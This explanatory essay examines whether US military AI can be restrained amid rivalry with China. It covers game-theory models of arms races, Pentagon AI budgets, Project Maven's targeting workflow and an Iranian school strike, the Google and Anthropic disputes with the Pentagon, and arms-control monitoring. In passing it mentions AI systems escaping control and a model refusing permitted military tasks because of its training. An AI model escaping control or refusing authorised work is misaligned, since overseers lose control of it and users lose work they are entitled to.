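# Whether a major power's military AI can be restrained once rival states pursue it

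## The argument that restraint fails when rivals arm

Military AI is artificial intelligence that armed forces use for fighting, planning or administration. It includes software that sorts intelligence, recommends targets, advises commanders, steers drones and processes paperwork. The United States and China lead in the technology, and both governments treat it as part of their rivalry. Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that China's latest five-year plan includes the aim to "seize the commanding heights of science and technology development".

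Restraint means a state builds, fields or uses less of a technology than it could. Arms control is cooperation between potential enemies to limit the development, possession or use of a weapon. In an arms race, rival states build up weapons in response to each other. The usual objection to restraint on military AI is that somebody else will build it anyway. People who make this objection say that an American government that held back would give China the advantage, or leave the United States exposed to North Korea or Iran.

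### The premises and the people who hold them

Politicians tend to give the argument in a sentence. Spelled out, it needs four premises to reach its conclusion:

1. The state that leads in AI gains a large military and economic advantage over the others.
2. At least one adversary will build military AI, whatever the major power does.
3. Neither a treaty nor an export ban will dependably stop that adversary.
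4. A major power that holds back while an adversary builds ends up worse off than if it had built too.
5. Therefore restraint fails, and the major power should build as fast as it can.

Donald Trump made this argument briefly on 13 September 2026, when a reporter asked him whether the AI industry should slow down, as Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, had urged the day before. Trump said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted "to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, accepted "some guardrails" but said that losing America's edge over China would threaten national security.

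The officials who introduced the administration's AI Action Plan in July 2025 expected the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" to set global standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits", The Hill reported. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), supporters of the race see only two possible futures, one with American AI that carries democratic values and one with a Chinese alternative.

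Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, turned the argument into orders. The artificial intelligence strategy of the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, is a memorandum that Hegseth sent to senior commanders in January under the heading "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". Hegseth expects military AI to be "a race for the foreseeable future" and concludes that "speed wins", in a passage that appears in Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*. Commanders must accept, Hegseth continues, that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.)

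The argument predates the current administration. In 2023, under President Biden, the Pentagon's chief information officer, John Sherman, answered "No" to calls for a six-month pause in AI development, according to *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (Demarest, 2023). In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, put a "Manhattan Project-like program" at the top of its 32 recommendations, MeriTalk reported. The program would race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains. In September 2026, the Pentagon again refused to slow down, saying that doing so would help America's adversaries gain ground, according to *A Pentagon szerint nemzetbiztonsági érdek, hogy az USA megnyerje az AI-versenyt* (2026) in the Hungarian newspaper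 Népszava.

The belief that somebody will build the technology regardless extends well beyond the Pentagon. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, former Treasury official Connor Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the AI industry, where people assume that anything that can be invented eventually will be. The commentator Hunter Ash argues that nobody could enforce a treaty: "Winner takes all, and there is no pause button." *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, quotes that line to rebut it.

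Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a version of the argument that allows for caution. In 2024 he recommended that the United States compete hard because a "healthy lead" would give it time to spend on safety later. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote this in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) and object that the plan depends on the government wanting to use its lead for safety.

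The conclusion goes further than the premises support. If all four are true, a major power should not hold back alone, but it does not follow that it should build as fast as it can, since it might only need to keep level with its rivals.

The word "wins" is also ambiguous. In testimony to Congress, Beall (2025) distinguished two races with China. The first is for commercial dominance and the economic, military and geopolitical advantage it brings. The second is for superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. A state that falls behind in the first race can catch up, because the leader's advantage needs constant renewal. The second might have a finishing line, after which the loser cannot catch up. Trump's slogan fits the second race much better, but most current military uses of AI belong to the first.

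### What "fails" can mean

The argument that restraint fails when rivals arm may mean that the rival keeps building regardless, that the restrained power becomes afraid or impatient and starts building again, or that it continues to hold back and is worse off as a result. These are separate claims, and each can be checked against any past case of restraint.

The answers can differ. A rival may cheat but gain little, because the weapon is less useful than it hoped or the other side can deter the rival by other means. A government may drop a limit its rival was keeping, after an election or because a new enemy has appeared. A state may also lose out under a limit everybody obeys if it needed the weapon more than the others did. So proof that a rival cheated shows only that the limit did not bind the rival.

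"Worse off" also needs a comparison. The argument assumes that the rival will build military AI regardless, so a state that held back should be compared with the same state in an arms race, not with the same state leading a rival that stood still. Measured this way, the disadvantage of restraint may be much smaller.

### Which rival, and which kind of restraint

China could match or overtake the United States in AI, but hardly anyone expects North Korea or Iran to do so. The worry about these weaker states is that they will do harm with whatever AI they obtain, even if they obtain it late. Racing is a poor response to that worry, because a better American model does not stop North Korea from obtaining a worse one, though it may help defend against it. The argument that restraint fails when rivals arm usually combines the two cases, pairing the certainty that a state like North Korea will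 ignore the rules with the fear of falling behind China.

Restraint can be unilateral, where a state holds back regardless of what its rivals do, or mutual, where it holds back only if they do too. The premise that a state ends up worse off if it alone abstains counts against unilateral restraint, but not against a deal that both sides keep. Superville and Tang reported that Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over fears about AI, called for such a deal in September 2026, urging "mutual slowing" by the United States and China. David Sacks, a White House adviser, told the heads of the AI companies that they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence. Such an agreement would be mutual restraint among the companies but unilateral restraint by the country.

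Talks between rivals do not amount to mutual restraint. After Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September 2026, the US and Chinese governments agreed on a dialogue about superintelligence and a channel for reporting incidents. Lonergan does not call this arms control, because it would not restrain either side's AI and includes no way to check that the parties keep an agreement.

Denial is a separate policy. A state keeps the technology from its rival, for example through export controls, and need not hold back itself. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, combines denial with racing when he calls for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). But anyone who favours denial has to give up some of the fatalism, because if export controls can slow a rival, then what the rival builds depends on what others do.

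### The security dilemma

Two states that want only safety can still end up in an arms race. Suppose one develops AI to find submarines so that it can protect its coast. The other keeps part of its nuclear force on submarines and relies on their staying hidden to deter an attack. This second state is now less safe, so it builds more missiles. The first state sees the missiles but cannot know that they are only a response to its own work. This is called the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to be safer make another less safe, so both arm.

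The political scientist Robert Jervis set out the idea, known as the security dilemma, in a 1978 article. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) note in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* that the dilemma is most severe when states cannot tell offensive from defensive capabilities. AI makes this problem worse than planes and missiles do. Rendall and colleagues observe that AI systems cannot be counted, and that tests of what they can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments with the same facts may therefore disagree about who is ahead, and each may prepare for the worst case.

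The security dilemma supports the argument against restraint by explaining why even a peaceful rival might arm. But it also weakens the argument's assumption that the rival will build military AI whatever the major power does, because in a security dilemma the rival arms partly in response to the major power. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may start racing because Americans have persuaded themselves that it already is.

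### The prisoner's dilemma in numbers

The standard model of such a trap is the prisoner's dilemma, devised in 1950 by Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. It is named after a story about two suspects questioned separately by police. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if neither talked than if both did. Martin thinks that the AI companies see their contest as "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which no company will slow down without some assurance about the others.

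Two states each score the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). A state gets 4 if it races while its rival shows restraint, 3 if both show restraint, 2 if both race, and 1 if it shows restraint while its rival races. In each cell below, state A's score comes first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. A therefore does better to race in either case. The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. The argument against unilateral restraint is therefore correct for a single round.

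States rarely meet only once. Suppose that they play round after round with no known end, and that each restrains until it catches the other racing, after which it races for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a state gives to the next round compared with the present one, and suppose that cheating comes to light after *n* rounds. A state that keeps the deal gets 3 in every round, and the weighted total is

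3 / (1 − *d*).

A cheat gets 4 for *n* rounds and 2 in every round after that, which comes to

(4 − 2*dⁿ*) / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the deal is at least as good as cheating when 3 ≥ 4 − 2*dⁿ*, or *dⁿ* ≥ 1/2. With *d* = 0.9, restraint holds if the delay is six rounds (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53) but fails if it is seven (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). A more patient state, with *d* = 0.99, could tolerate a delay of up to 68 rounds. The states don't have to trust each other, but each has to care about the future and expect to catch cheating in time.

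The figure of 1/2 comes from the payoffs, and a larger payoff for cheating raises it. If the 4 is replaced with a 10, to represent a contest in which the winner takes nearly everything, the condition becomes *dⁿ* ≥ 7/8. With *d* = 0.9, restraint then survives a delay of at most one round.

Restraint can also fail because the contest may end. If both sides know which round is the last, they will race in it, since no punishment can follow. That removes the reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first. Abraham and colleagues make a related point about AGI, which they model as an event that could come in any round and end the game. If the example above includes a one-in-ten chance of such an ending each round, the weight on the next round falls from 0.9 to 0.81. The longest delay that restraint can survive then drops from six rounds to three, even without counting the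 prize for reaching AGI first. Ash's claim that there is "no pause button" implies that the ending is near and the prize enormous. If that is right, the arithmetic supports his claim, though much less so for ordinary military software, which armies will go on replacing for decades.

### When the race itself is dangerous

So far, racing has hurt nobody except a rival that holds back. Now suppose that it also carries a danger for both sides, such as an accident, an accidental war or an AI system that escapes control. Take 2 points from each state whenever either of them races:

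| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| A races | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If B restrains, A now does better by restraining too, getting 3 instead of 2. If B races, A still does better by racing, getting 0 instead of −1. The game now has two equilibria, or pairs of choices where neither side gains by switching alone: both restrain, or both race. Any shared loss greater than 1 has this effect. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can bring down a stag together but will settle for a rabbit if they doubt each other. Katzke and Futerman (2024) call the race to superintelligence a "trust dilemma" for the same reason.

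Abraham and colleagues give the general condition for a prisoner's dilemma. Let *A* be the value of developing AGI first, *B* the value of coming second, *c* the shared cost if anyone accelerates, and *x* the chance that a country at normal speed still comes first against one that accelerates. The gain from accelerating against a rival at normal speed is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is smaller, mutual restraint is stable. For instance, if *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.25, the gain is 2, so mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost is above 2.

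The model treats the two countries as equals, which fits a rival like China but not one like North Korea. If a leading country would beat a weak rival 95 times in 100 at normal speed and 98 times in 100 at full speed, accelerating is worth only 3% of the difference between finishing first and second, so a fairly small danger outweighs the benefit. Using a separate RAND model, Root (2026) likewise finds in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* that shared risks that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

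The philosophy teacher's post, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, argues that racing alone against a rival that pauses is a bad bet if the chance *p* that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it is high enough. If winning is worth *W*, catastrophe does harm *D* and nobody building counts as zero, the bet is bad once *p* exceeds *W* / (*W* + *D*). That threshold is 10% for someone who thinks catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% for someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that leaders may value winning more than these examples assume, for example because they hope superintelligence will save them from ageing and death. If they value winning as much as they fear catastrophe, the threshold is 50%.

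Whether to race depends on how leaders themselves estimate the danger. According to Superville and Tang, Trump said of those warning about AI that "they're bringing up things that won't happen". Hegseth told commanders to treat slowness as the greater risk. By their own estimates the shared danger is small, so they face a prisoner's dilemma, and racing is the consistent choice. A Chinese leader with a higher estimate would face a different game. Abraham and colleagues assume in their model that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they list this as a limitation.

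Even when both states fear a race, mutual racing remains an equilibrium because each will race if it expects the other to. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether the rival would build military AI regardless of what the other state does. But if two racers create more danger than one, a state can do better by restraining itself even when its rival races. Suppose that, before counting the danger, a state facing a racer gets 1 point by restraining itself and 2 by racing. If the danger subtracts 2 points from each state when one races and 4 when both do, the state gets −1 by restraining itself and −2 by racing. Whether a second racer would add enough danger in the case of AI is an open question, and the answer may differ between a superintelligence and a targeting program.

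### Dual use

All of this requires detecting cheating in time, which is hard when a forbidden technology looks like an ordinary one. Most technology is dual use, meaning it has both civilian and military applications. Arms control depends on how these applications overlap, which political scientists describe by two properties.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military use from its civilian use. A small camera drone has little of it, because the same drone can film a wedding or find targets for artillery, and nobody can tell from the drone which use its owner intends. The less distinguishable a technology is, the more closely inspectors have to look.

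Integration is how widely a technology is used across a state's armed forces and economy. Trucks, for example, are highly integrated because supermarkets, builders and armies all depend on them. Inspectors checking a limit on trucks would have to enter depots, ports and barracks, where they would see much besides trucks. This creates a transparency–security trade-off, because monitoring good enough to catch cheating may also expose a state's weaknesses.

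Military and civilian uses of much of AI are hard to distinguish. A language model that summarises contracts can also summarise intercepted messages, and the building that houses it looks the same from outside. Integration is also high and rising. GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that Hegseth's memorandum attributes the military race to commercial AI from America's private sector. In the repeated game, poor distinguishability lengthens *n*, the delay before anyone notices cheating, and high integration makes governments refuse the inspections that would shorten it. If a round is a year, the state with *d* = 0.9 could tolerate six years of hidden cheating, but only because the example holds the payoffs fixed. Six years of undetected AI work would probably change the payoffs drastically, so restraint is likely to survive only a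 much shorter delay.

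## How military money and civilian AI feed each other in the United States

The American armed forces now buy much of their AI from companies that sell the same models to offices and schools. Sixty years ago, AI researchers depended largely on military grants. A government can end a programme by cutting its funding, but it needs other means to restrain an industry that can support itself through commercial sales.

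### The years of military funding

The Department of Defense set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (now DARPA) in 1958, a few months after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. In 1962 the agency hired the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider to fund research on computers. Licklider and his successors gave large grants to a few institutions, mainly MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, and mostly let the researchers choose their own problems. The money paid for early AI laboratories and for Shakey, a robot in California that could plan its own way around a set of rooms and was not intended for combat.

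Congress grew impatient with open-ended research, and the Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Pentagon from funding work without a direct link to a military function. DARPA began to demand results it could use, and in the mid-1970s it cut its support for AI. Few others in the United States funded AI, so much of the field shrank.

DARPA returned in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about $1 billion on it over ten years. Japan's government had started a "Fifth Generation" project to build intelligent computers, and American officials' warnings that the United States might lose its lead helped win the money. DARPA promised the Army a vehicle that drove itself, the Air Force an electronic assistant for pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle. The planners assumed the necessary advances in chips and software would arrive on schedule, but most did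 not. The vehicle could follow a road in good light but had trouble with shadows. DARPA gave up on the vehicle before the end of the decade and moved much of the initiative's remaining money into faster computers.

The Japanese project also fell far short of its aims and ended in the 1990s. The United States had hurried to keep up with a competitor that was making little progress, though officials in 1983 could hardly have known that.

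Some of the military research later contributed to civilian products. DARPA held races for driverless vehicles between 2004 and 2007, and Google hired several of the leading competitors to build its self-driving car. A DARPA project on software assistants led to Siri, which Apple bought in 2010.

By then private money was taking over. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto used two video-game graphics cards to train the image-recognition program that set off the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. In 2017 Google employees published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. With so much private money available, the Pentagon can no longer starve American AI research of funds, as it could in 1975.

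### What the Pentagon spends and what the companies spend

In April 2026 the Department of War asked Congress for $1.45 trillion for fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October. Its *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* lists $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that link commanders across the services, including $46.0 billion for a "sovereign AI Arsenal". According to the department's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026), the arsenal would consist mainly of computing centres, some owned and run by contractors, and portable computers in containers for units in the field. A further $54.0 billion would go to autonomous and remotely operated vehicles in the air, on land and at sea.

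Private spending is far larger. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend a combined $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the total at nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

| Spending | Amount | Period | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
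| Pentagon: AI and joint command networks | $58.5 billion | Fiscal 2027 request, partly for several years | $46.0 billion depends on a special bill |
| Pentagon: autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | Fiscal 2027 request, partly for several years | $39.2 billion depends on the same bill |
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft: capital spending | $720–740 billion | Calendar 2026 | Over $515 billion spent by the end of September |

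In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that pace they would take 20 days to spend as much as the Pentagon's entire AI Arsenal provides over several years. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's figure includes warehouses and not every new data centre is for AI. If only half of the companies' spending counts, it would take 40 days.

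The Pentagon may not get $350 billion of the money it requested, including funds for the AI Arsenal and nearly all of its new drone programme, because it put that money in a bill that Republicans would pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a bare majority of the Senate approve budget measures. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026), the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which runs the drone programme, was to receive $53.6 billion through that bill and only $1 billion from the ordinary budget.

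The Republicans then did badly in the midterm elections of 3 November. McDougall (2026), in *Blue wave presages a defense-spending showdown*, judged that a reconciliation bill was probably no longer possible, and reported that the likely next chair of the House Armed Services Committee was talking about capping defence spending at $1 trillion. Trump and Hegseth still pressed the outgoing Congress to pass the $350 billion, but Rainey (2026), in *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense Package*, said the full request was unlikely to be approved.

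Senators have started to move some of the drone money into the ordinary budget. The summary of their draft bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' *Defense, 2027*, includes $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them, with an extra $3 billion for the autonomous warfare group. The senators argue in the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that progress needs steady funding and will not come from "one-time infusions of cash alone". They object only to how the Pentagon wants to pay for its drones.

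### What a cut would slow

If Congress refused the special bill and the Pentagon got little more than its ordinary budget, the armed forces would buy fewer drones, because the drone programme includes $16.9 billion for purchases. They would also go without most of the $13.5 billion for a supply network, the $4.5 billion for software that lets drones work together, and the $4.3 billion for training people to use them. Nobody else would pay for these things, because almost no civilian customers want them. Secure computers for secret data would also arrive later.

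A cut would slow the adoption of AI less than you might expect from these sums, because the Pentagon can move money around. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in June that if the special bill failed, the department would consider giving up some of its most expensive conventional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones (Freedberg 2026, *Pentagon may 'sacrifice' traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). To slow military AI by cutting the budget, Congress would have to limit the AI programmes as well as total spending.

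The commercial models that the Pentagon wants to adopt would hardly be affected. Its budget planners count on this, and found $1.5 billion in savings partly by dropping research that companies are likely to fund. The Army's science and technology budget would fall from about $4 billion to $2.9 billion, MeriTalk reported, while its total budget would grow by almost a quarter.

Military money still flows back to the industry. The AI Arsenal would buy chips and pay contractors, and the Pentagon wants another $20 billion to support loans that draw private investors into defence production. But the armed forces are a small customer for the biggest companies. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. The contracts total at most $800 million, about eight hours of capital spending by the four companies in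 the table.

A cut would also do little to reassure China, so it would barely ease the security dilemma. Chinese planners would see fewer American drones, but American companies would still be building data centres as fast as before, and the planners would have to assume that the Pentagon could rent or requisition that computing power in a crisis.

### How Maven works

The Pentagon therefore spends much of its effort fitting commercial AI into military routines. Its best-known attempt is Project Maven, which Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, started in April 2017. American drones over Iraq and Syria were recording far more video than analysts could watch, so Work's team hired companies to train software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. The data-analysis company Palantir later combined the software's output with other intelligence in a product called the Maven Smart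 System.

Suppose a missile launcher drives out of a shed in the desert. A drone films it and a satellite photographs it. Maven takes in these images along with radar data, intelligence reports and the positions of friendly forces. Image-recognition models draw a box around the launcher and attach a label and a confidence score. The software places the detection on a shared map, next to whatever intelligence agencies have already recorded about the site.

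An analyst looks at the detection and can nominate it as a target. Maven then suggests which aircraft or artillery could hit it, and with which munitions. Officers consider the law and the likely harm to civilians, and a commander approves or rejects the strike. Afterwards, new images go into the system so analysts can check what the strike destroyed.

Maven's output is a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. The protection this offers depends on what that person can check. An officer can see whether the object in the box looks like a launcher, but it is much harder to tell that the record on a building is ten years out of date.

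### Maven in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that, with Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

The first day's total of 1,000 targets works out at one every 86 seconds. If checking a target takes ten minutes, checking all of them takes 167 hours, or about a day for seven people working without a break. A large military can manage that, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. So the pace alone does not prove that humans were only rubber-stamping the results, though it leaves little time to reconsider targets found during the fighting.

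On the same day, a Tomahawk missile destroyed an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Iranian authorities recorded 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) attributes the strike to old data in Maven that still marked the school as part of a military compound. Its source is a Military Times article, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), which reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. The evidence against Maven itself is weak, and its part in the mistake is uncertain. An out-of-date record can also mislead planners who use paper maps, but a faster process gives people fewer chances to notice it.

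Pentagon officials have long hoped that better analysis would spare civilians. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of military AI in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced civilian harm. Harm rose after the technology arrived, but American strikes also became much more frequent in those years, so the software may not have caused the rise. Palantir has since made civilian protection part of its sales pitch to a divided Washington, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

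The war also tests the premise that the leader in AI gains a large military advantage. The United States had far better AI than Iran and hit targets very quickly. O'Connor reported that, nearly nine months later, Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and danger was keeping most oil tankers out of the Strait of Hormuz. Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as designed. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thought that "leaders have conflated speed/scale with military victory".

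A power that had held back on targeting software would have lost speed in this war, but it is not obvious that it would have lost much else. Nobody can test how the war would have gone without Maven, and a few minutes might matter more against an equal opponent than they did here.

### Google's refusal in 2018

If the industry no longer needs the Pentagon's money, it may be able to restrain military AI itself. The first attempt came at Google, which was among the companies that trained Maven's early image-recognition models. Most of its staff learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to cancel the work and keep Google out of "the business of war". They feared that the military could easily use the software to kill, and that Google would lose the public's trust. Google's managers and the Pentagon replied that the software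 only flagged images for people to review, and that this would save lives.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in March 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. The company remained open to other military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

The government did not punish Google, although General Joseph Dunford, the country's most senior military officer, complained to the Senate in 2019 that Google's work in China was indirectly helping the Chinese military. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, and Palantir became the main one. In 2024 Palantir won a five-year contract to extend Maven to thousands of users at five combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations (Albon, 2024, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project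 Maven AI tools*). By September 2026 more than 100,000 people were using the system, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

In February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, Google removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said that "democracies should lead in AI development". Here a company was making the argument that restraint fails when rivals arm. Google also had business rivals to consider, since OpenAI had dropped its blanket ban on military uses a year earlier. Five months after the change, Google took one of the $200 million contracts, and in December 2025 the Pentagon made Google's Gemini the first model on a new AI platform for its staff.

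### Anthropic's refusal in 2026

Unlike the Google employees of 2018, Anthropic wanted to work with the military. It signed its contract in July 2025, and its Claude models ran on classified networks. It asked for assurances about only two uses: fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted the models for "all lawful purposes", according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

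Dario Amodei argued that current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without human involvement, but he did not rule out such weapons in the future. He also argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can legally buy scattered records of a person's movements and web browsing, and AI can now combine them into a profile of anyone, at a scale lawmakers never considered.

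Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use. They objected to a private company having a say in military operations, which they regard as a matter for the law and the chain of command. They also worried that a commander might discover a supplier's limits in the middle of an operation. Unlike a missile, a language model may refuse a task because of its training, which the customer cannot fully inspect.

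The talks collapsed in February 2026. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might let an enemy sabotage military systems. The designation barred defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work, which threatened Anthropic with a much larger loss than a $200 million contract.

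Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified networks. It accepted the wording about all lawful purposes, but said the contract excluded mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control. These limits resemble Anthropic's, but they depend on existing law and on Pentagon policy, which the Pentagon can change.

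Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one of the designations. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the Pentagon had engaged in "unlawful retaliation", as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*.

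A month later the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block uses the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering a further appeal.

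### Whether a supplier can restrain the state

Neither refusal restrained a foreign rival or stopped the American government for long. Maven grew after Google left. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic the day the talks failed, and the Iran war began the next morning. Both outcomes largely fit the argument against unilateral restraint.

Google was easy to replace because it left when Maven was a small experiment. Claude was harder to replace because it had become part of working systems, and the Pentagon was still removing it in September, seven months after the break. Integration gives a supplier some power to cause delay, but it also gives the government a reason to punish the supplier harshly, and every other AI company has now seen it do so.

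A joint refusal by all the leading companies would be harder to get around. The government would have to compel them, build its own models or use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the maker's permission. But each company would be tempted to take the contracts that the others had turned down, as OpenAI did in February. The companies face the same prisoner's dilemma as the states, but with less time to punish a defector.

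Congress can bind every supplier and the Pentagon at once by passing a law. If it banned the two uses that Anthropic objected to, a contract for "all lawful purposes" would exclude them. Congress can also withhold money. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill would limit the autonomous warfare group's funds and Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over reports that earlier laws required.

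## Limits between great powers on battleships and nuclear missiles

Congress can bind the Pentagon by law, but to bind a foreign rival, a government needs the rival's agreement and a way to check that the rival keeps it. The great powers managed this several times in the twentieth century, first with battleships and later with nuclear missiles, although they have mostly armed without agreed limits.

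In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) find it puzzling that arms control is rare, since rivals could save a lot of money by agreeing on the balance of power that an arms race would produce anyway. The usual explanation is that states fear secret cheating, but a state can calm that fear by letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman try to explain why states so rarely do.

### What a deal between rivals requires

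In the model, state A fears that state B will build a new weapon. The two states dispute something, such as a border province, and in every round A offers B a share of it. B can accept the offer and still work on the weapon in secret. If the work succeeds, A finds out and has to offer B more from then on. A can stop bargaining and start a war or an arms race, either of which harms both sides. Under a deal, B agrees not to build the weapon and A makes more generous offers in return, but A stops making them if it catches B working on the weapon.

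Suppose that B admits no inspectors, so A relies on its own spies and satellites. A deal is then possible if, and only if,

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ −*k* + δλ(*W* − *V*).

- δ is the weight on the next round, like *d* in the repeated game described earlier.
- λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon.
- τ is the chance that A detects a round of work that has not yet produced it.
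- *k* is what a round of work costs B.
- *S* is what the two states together gain from a deal, compared with having none.
- *W* is what the future is worth to B once it has the weapon.
- *V* is what the future is worth to B if the deal collapses before it has the weapon.

The right-hand side is what B can expect to gain from a round of cheating, and the left-hand side is the most B can expect to lose, since A can take away no more than the whole benefit of the deal.

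For example, let each round of peace be worth 1 to the two states together. With δ = 0.95, the whole future is worth 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20. Without a deal, suppose A would get 13 and B would get 5, so *S* = 2. If the weapon would raise B's 5 to 11, then *W* − *V* = 6. Let λ = 0.1 and *k* = 0.2. The right-hand side is −0.2 + 0.95 × 0.1 × 6 = 0.37, and the left-hand side is 0.19 + 1.71τ. The deal therefore holds if τ is at least 0.18 / 1.71, or about 0.11.

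This threshold is fairly low. If B kept cheating, A would catch it before it had the weapon only about half the time, but that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. The threshold rises quickly for more dangerous weapons. τ would have to be at least 0.37 if B could finish the weapon in half the time (λ = 0.2), and at least 0.44 if the original weapon were worth twice as much to B.

The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why some limits are easier to check than others. Coe and Vaynman note that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a total ban, because a few hidden weapons matter less when both sides already have many. Dual use lowers τ, which makes monitoring harder. For example, a cyber weapon looks much like other software, whereas a spy can recognise a battleship.

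### How inspections can wreck a deal

If A's spies and satellites are not good enough, B can raise τ by admitting inspectors. But inspectors see more than the banned weapon, and A may be tempted to use what they learn in a war or an arms race.

In the example, B could get about 6 by expelling the inspectors and starting work on the weapon, and A could get 13 from a conflict. Together they need 19 of the 20 available, so some division satisfies both. If what the inspectors learn raises A's prospects in a conflict from 13 to 15, the two states need 21, and the transparency–security trade-off rules out any deal, even if the inspectors would catch every violation. Coe and Vaynman show that without the trade-off, the states in their model could always find a deal.

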